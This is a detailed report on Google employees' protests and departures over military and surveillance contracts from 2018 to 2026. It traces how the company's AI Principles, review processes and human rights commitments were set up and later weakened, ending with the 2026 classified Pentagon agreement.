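Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout, her managers told her she would be demoted and lose half the people who reported to her. After she complained to human resources, her manager began ignoring her, and someone told her to take medical leave although she was not ill. She said Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer. Whittaker's dispute began after Google dropped an AI ethics council whose membership she and other employees had opposed. She wrote that she could stay at Google only if she gave up her AI ethics work there and at AI Now.

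Google answered, "There has been no retaliation here," and said that it often gave people new assignments. It explained the elimination of LaJeunesse's job in much the same way. Outsiders find this explanation hard to test because Google does reorganise often. If Google did reverse Stapleton's demotion, it presumably saw some problem with it, though companies also back down to avoid lawsuits. LaJeunesse, too, said that Google made him an offer only after he hired a lawyer. Employees who cannot afford a lawyer may be less likely to get a decision reversed.

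Stapleton and Whittaker held a meeting on retaliation that about 10,000 employees watched, live or on video, according to an internal post cited by Fortune (2019). Stapleton left by early June, and AfroTech quoted her explanation that she expected more public shunning if she stayed. Whittaker resigned in July. By then four of the seven organisers had left, according to Towson University's summary of a Wired article.

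### The dismissals of 2019

On 25 November 2019 Google fired four software engineers: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Bergen and Eidelson (2019) reported that Google told staff the four had committed "clear and repeated violations" of data security rules and opened documents unrelated to their jobs. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had organised colleagues against work for US Customs and Border Protection, and had found signs in internal documents that Google intended to seek contracts with the agency. CBS News reported that Berland had criticised the company on an internal message tool.

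In December Google also fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer. The company had hired IRI Consultants, a firm that helps employers resist unions. Spiers had written a pop-up telling colleagues who visited the firm's website that they had a "right to participate in protected concerted activities".

Berland said any employee could open the documents and calendars in question. Google called the conduct a serious violation. Both can be true if Google's rules barred staff from reading files that its systems let them open. Duke said employees had protested the rule when Google introduced it, because they expected managers to enforce it selectively. Employees had found out what Dragonfly did by reading internal code, so a rule limiting what they could open made another such discovery less likely.

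The workers took their case to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces employees' right to act together over working conditions. According to Abril (2020), in *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*, the board investigated for a year and issued a complaint on 2 December 2020, alleging that Google had illegally spied on workers and fired Berland and Spiers. An NLRB complaint is an accusation made before any ruling.

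The agency had at first rejected the claims of the other three, who had all organised against the border work. It reversed that decision on appeal after President Biden replaced its general counsel, according to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*. The law clearly covers protests about pay or unions, but it is less clear whether it covers protests about a company's customers. At the trial, which began in August 2021, Google's lawyer argued that employees had no right to protest against the company's clients.

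The trial stalled because Google wanted to keep 1,507 documents about its work with IRI confidential. A judge who reviewed them found that Google's director of employment law had described a campaign called Project Vivian as an effort to persuade employees "that unions suck". This is good evidence of hostility to unions, but it does not prove why Google dismissed these five people.

Eidelson (2021) reported in *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* that Berland had settled separately that year. In March 2022 Google settled with the other four and with two colleagues who said it had unlawfully disciplined them. None of the four got their jobs back, and the terms and the documents stayed secret. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, said Kent Walker, who had answered LaJeunesse's memo in 2017, had been due to be cross-examined. The last entry in the official docket, the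 NLRB's *Google, LLC and Alphabet Inc., a single employer*, is a judge's order of 19 March 2022.

Google said it was pleased to avoid years of legal proceedings and stood by its security policies. Spiers, who had wanted her job back, said "this is not what worker power looks like". The settlement left open whether the law protects employees who protest against a customer, the question that mattered most to anyone opposing a military or border contract.

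### Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, so examining the harms of AI was part of her job. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper about large language models, the technology behind some of Google's search results. She said in Fortune's *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022) that they wanted to warn against the rush to build ever larger models. In November Megan Kacholia, a senior research manager, demanded that Gebru retract the paper, according to Fortune (2021).

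Gebru left in early December, within days of the NLRB complaint. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. According to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Dean, who had met Poulson two years earlier, told staff that Gebru had set conditions and would resign unless Google met them. The disagreement is partly over whether a conditional threat to resign is a resignation. Even by Dean's account, Google could have kept negotiating but chose to end her employment.

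In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, and reduced the responsibilities of Samy Bengio, a research manager, who resigned in April. Gebru's job had let her publish criticism, but the demand to retract a paper showed how much that freedom depended on her managers. The dispute brought her work more readers. Gebru said, "I don't think the paper would have made waves if they didn't fire me."

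### Did LaJeunesse's seniority help him?

| Who | Position | Main request | Channel | How the job ended | Google's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven objectors | About a dozen employees | End the contract | Internal protest, then the press | Resigned | The work was a non-offensive test |
| Poulson | Senior research scientist | Answers on Dragonfly and ethical limits | Managers, then press and Senate | Resigned | No comment on individuals |
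| Fong-Jones | Developer advocate | Action on the walkout's demands | Internal and public criticism | Resigned | No known dispute |
| Stapleton, Whittaker | Marketing manager; head of a research group | Action on harassment; an end to retaliation | Walkout, open letter | Resigned, alleging retaliation | No retaliation |
| Five engineers, 2019 | Software and security engineers | No border contracts; freedom to organise | Internal organising, then the NLRB | Dismissed | Security violations |
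| Gebru | Co-lead of Ethical AI | Conditions for staying after the demand to retract her paper | Internal emails | Disputed | Accepted her resignation |
| LaJeunesse | Global head of international relations | Human rights program | Private memos and meetings | Role eliminated; declined another | Reorganisation |

LaJeunesse was far more senior than the petitioners, which gave him access they lacked. He knew of Dragonfly early, and Walker answered his memo within the month, whereas Poulson reached Dean only after giving notice.

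LaJeunesse's access did not give him control over the result. Google eventually brought in a colleague to oversee policy on Dragonfly, according to an account of LaJeunesse's essay in The Verge Today. The petitioners won more in 2018, but LaJeunesse was asking for lasting limits on every product, which is harder to grant than dropping one contract. The petitioners' request for a permanent say also failed.

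By 2017 executives needed his knowledge of China less than they had after 2010. His private approach also made it easy for them to delay. An open letter with thousands of signatures can leak, so executives pay a price for ignoring it. LaJeunesse's memo carried no such risk unless he was prepared to quit or speak publicly, and he did neither while he still had his role. He gave his detailed account about nine months after leaving, when Google had already terminated Dragonfly. (In 2026 a Google director resigned over the Pentagon deal, TechRadar reported, and the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes months of appeals to senior people, nearly all of whom declined to act.)

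These cases are a poor guide to what usually happens to someone who objects, because they became known only when people spoke to reporters, wrote public letters or filed charges. BuzzFeed News mentioned one employee who moved to another team after the Dragonfly leak, but most people who do that attract no attention. Someone who quietly persuades a manager to drop a feature has little reason to tell a newspaper, and might lose influence by doing so. If LaJeunesse had stayed at Google, few outsiders would have heard about his arguments over China. Other people may have lost their jobs and signed agreements not to talk about it. It is therefore impossible to say what share of objectors Google punished, or how often private persuasion worked.

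## Did Google's internal checks grow stronger afterwards?

After the protests, Google wrote limits on its AI work, had staff review projects against them, and later opened a human rights office. But its executives could change or remove all of these checks, and in February 2025 they dropped the list of uses that Google had promised not to pursue. Google still seems to have withdrawn from a Pentagon drone contest in February 2026 because of a review. Two months later, it signed a classified agreement that gives it no veto over the military's lawful uses of its AI.

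### The AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, days after telling staff that it would not renew Maven. Besides general aims such as safety and fairness, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms
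- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The first item allowed Google to go ahead with a risky project if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three items had no such exception.

Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, found the pledge's wording loose on the day Google published it. Much depended on the word "purpose". Software built to aim missiles is plainly a weapon, but a general AI model that a customer might use for targeting is harder to classify. The human rights clause had the same weakness, and Google itself decided what a product's purpose was.

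In December 2018 Kent Walker, who had answered LaJeunesse's memo the year before, described how Google applied its AI principles. A "responsible innovation" team first assessed each project, senior experts advised on harder questions, and a council of executives decided the hardest cases. Walker said Google had completed more than 100 reviews and was holding back a general facial recognition service. The process could therefore stop a product, but executives made the final decision. In early 2024 Google split up the responsible innovation team.

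The principles also had an early effect on military work. In October 2018 Google declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reports that the company cited its new principles. *Google won’t bid on $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing deal* (2018), a Bloomberg report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, likewise gives a possible conflict with the company's values as the reason. But Google also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the work, so it may have given up a contract it had little chance of winning.

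Google soon returned to military work. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, which they believed broke the principles. TIME described a growing dispute between DeepMind, which had pledged never to work on military technology, and the cloud division, which was selling DeepMind's AI to governments and militaries. LaJeunesse had similarly worried about the cloud division's independence from his own team.

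### An outside council and a human rights office

On 26 March 2019 Walker announced an outside council of eight people to advise Google on the ethics of AI. It was to meet four times that year and had no power to stop a project. Employees had wanted outsiders to have some say over the company's AI, but they had no part in choosing the council's members. One member, Kay Coles James, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to remove her, citing her opposition to transgender rights, and another member gave up his seat. Google's executives dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, rather than argue over its members.

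Since LaJeunesse left, Google has adopted the core of his proposal on paper. On its website, it now commits itself to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN's guiding principles for business. It has a central Human Rights Program and a global head of human rights, Alexandria Walden. But as far as is publicly known, the program cannot block a launch or a contract.

Some investors also wanted a board committee on human rights risks, but shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, voted down the proposal in June 2020. Outside investors could not have passed it without Page and Brin, who held a majority of the votes. The board has since added human rights to the risks that its Audit and Compliance Committee reviews.

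| Check | Who ran it | Could it stop a deal? | Who could remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of excluded uses, 2018 | Google's reviewers and executives | Yes, if they judged that the list applied | Executives |
| AI project reviews | Review staff, then a council of executives | Yes | Executives |
| Outside council, 2019 | Eight invited experts | No, it could only advise | Executives |
| Human Rights Program | Google's human rights staff | No known power to | Executives |
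| Audit and Compliance Committee | Alphabet directors | Only by pressing executives or going to the full board | The board |

### Google drops the list

In February 2025 Google rewrote the principles and dropped the list of excluded uses. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as a reason in a blog post he co-wrote, The Next Web reported. Google also called for companies and governments to work together on AI for national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

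The new principles still call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis argued in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said Google had always weighed benefits against harms, and that the benefits had to be substantially greater. He also said the world had become more dangerous, so companies could not assume that democratic values would win.

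He was right that the test was old, but in 2018 it had applied only to the first item on the list. Google had ruled out weapons, surveillance that broke international norms and technology whose purpose violated human rights, whatever their benefits. After the revision, it could apply the test to those projects too. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, objected in his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later.

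Google had made the promise on its own website, so the company could withdraw it there. The commitment to outside standards that LaJeunesse proposed would have helped only in part. Google could not have changed the UN declaration, but it could have stopped promising to follow it.

### The drone contest

Early in 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Its proposal advanced, but on 11 February Google told the government it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

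Google gave other reasons. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", and that a spokesperson said it wanted to concentrate on work where its models were most effective. The records show that the review came first, which is decent evidence that it mattered, but they don't rule out the official explanation. If the review was decisive, it is the best example from these years of an internal check stopping military work without a public protest, although it came late, after Google had submitted a proposal.

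### The classified agreement

By then the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use an AI system for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged these actions in court.

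In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) initially counted more than 160 signatures from Google, and The Next Web later put the number at about 800. Turner also organised a petition from about 250 colleagues asking Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, to prevent a deal that violated those limits.

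On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse all classified work. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) quotes their argument that classified uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also asked Google to disclose its existing military contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. Staff had asked for much the same in the first Dragonfly letter eight years earlier.

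About 0.3% of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees had signed by that day, compared with about 4.5% of Google's workforce for the Maven letter. But the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The Next Web reported that a third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

Google signed at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported the main terms, which Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed. The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions about operations.

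The contract also states that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. "Should not" normally expresses an expectation; a binding term would say "shall not". Legal experts told Nolan of Fortune that the wording imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, though some outlets, such as IBTimes UK in *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026), reported that the contract bars these uses. One of the experts, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thought that OpenAI had obtained a firmer guarantee on some kinds of domestic surveillance, but warned that other parts of its contract might undermine it.

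A stricter promise would still have been hard to check. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google cannot see what users ask its models to do there. The signers had objected to all classified work for this reason.

Google answered that it supported the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight. It said that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on standard industry terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Walker, by then president of global affairs, defended the contract to employees the day after it was signed.

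There is a serious case for Google's position. In a democracy, elected governments and courts normally decide how the armed forces may act. The Pentagon argued that companies should not set the rules in wartime, and said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Google had just seen what happened to Anthropic for refusing, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

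A promise to stay within the law does not prevent US agencies from buying personal data from brokers and analysing it with AI. According to the experts Nolan consulted, this is legal and could in practice amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

Google's reviewers could also judge the contest to control drone swarms by its obvious military use. The classified April agreement lets the Pentagon choose the uses later, in secret, so Google had to approve them without knowing what they would be. Turner asked how the company could weigh benefits against harms under those conditions.

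### Turner's review body

Turner had tried to give Google a different contract to offer. In March 2026 he drafted a 25-page framework with two rules for sales of AI to government bodies that use force or police powers. The first would require people to keep appropriate control over each use of force. The second would bar governments from using the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of individuals they were not already investigating.

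A review body of seven senior staff, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts. Two seats would go to the cloud division. The body could delay a deal for up to ten days but could not block it. If executives overruled it, a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose this. To dissolve the body, Google would have to give notice and reveal any problems the body had found that the company had not fixed. Turner added these rules because he thought Google's leaders had quietly weakened the 2018 principles.

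Turner asked Dean over lunch on 17 March to lead the body. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons and had just signed a court brief backing Anthropic. By Turner's account, Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. They did not answer at first, and then one referred him to their staff, who seemed enthusiastic but said a reply would take months. He wrote again to ask for a decision either way and heard nothing before Google signed.

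LaJeunesse told a similar story about his human rights program. By their own accounts, neither he nor Turner ever received a clear refusal. LaJeunesse met new reservations for two years, while Turner was passed between offices for a few weeks. Neither could get anyone to decide, although both had good access for a time.

This comparison relies on two one-sided accounts. Washington Post reporters saw some of LaJeunesse's emails. Turner has published his framework, but he described private conversations only briefly and acknowledged that readers could not verify them. The executives' silence is also weaker evidence of resistance in Turner's case, because he was a research scientist who sent busy people a long legal document in the middle of a negotiation, and they may have put it aside.

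Hassabis had argued against this kind of structure in general. In passages that Turner quotes from a book about DeepMind, he said that such a board would probably fail to act well "when it came to the crunch". He also thought that rules written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. After failing to secure legal independence for DeepMind inside Google, he came to believe that he could do more by earning the trust of Google's leaders and being present when they made decisions.

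Turner replied that a person at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. The April agreement supports Turner's argument, because Hassabis was at the table and the known terms contain no binding limits on surveillance or weapons beyond those already in law. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but there is no public evidence that he did.

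People with a say in decisions can also leave or step back. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind and Dean left Google, Fortune (2026) reported. Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai and does not hold the title of chief executive. Turner's design had a similar weakness because he had built it around the chief scientist, Dean, who left within five months of their lunch.

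### The resignations of 2026

Turner left after the signing and published his account in July. René Mayrhofer, the director responsible for Android platform security, announced his resignation in June. In a farewell note titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", he called his departure "unavoidable" after the Pentagon deal, according to Business Today (2026). He also complained that Google had quietly given up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral. Turner wrote in July that Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the agreement.

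Two more employees resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, had written the day after the signing that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there, but he stayed another five months. When he resigned, he told the BBC that Google's oversight was not sufficient for the safe use of AI in military and classified settings.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, stopped work the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and formally left on 20 October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she also objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. In April she had said that managers mostly answered workers' concerns by asking them to trust leaders to sign good contracts.

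According to EconoTimes, Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use rules, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Both claims may well be true, but a review before signing cannot catch a use the customer chooses later, and Turner had written to the heads of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud in February about immigration contracts and received no reply.

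Some of the staff who stayed looked for a check that managers could not remove alone. In May, DeepMind workers in Britain began a campaign for what would be the first union at a leading AI lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after employees objected in 2018. The court brief for Anthropic, which Dean and other Google researchers had signed, added to their concern that Google might back out again. Turner, who had recruited Dean and several other signers, believes this made the Pentagon more hesitant. If so, it delayed the agreement by a few weeks at most, and Google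 may have accepted permissive terms partly to show that it was now a reliable supplier.
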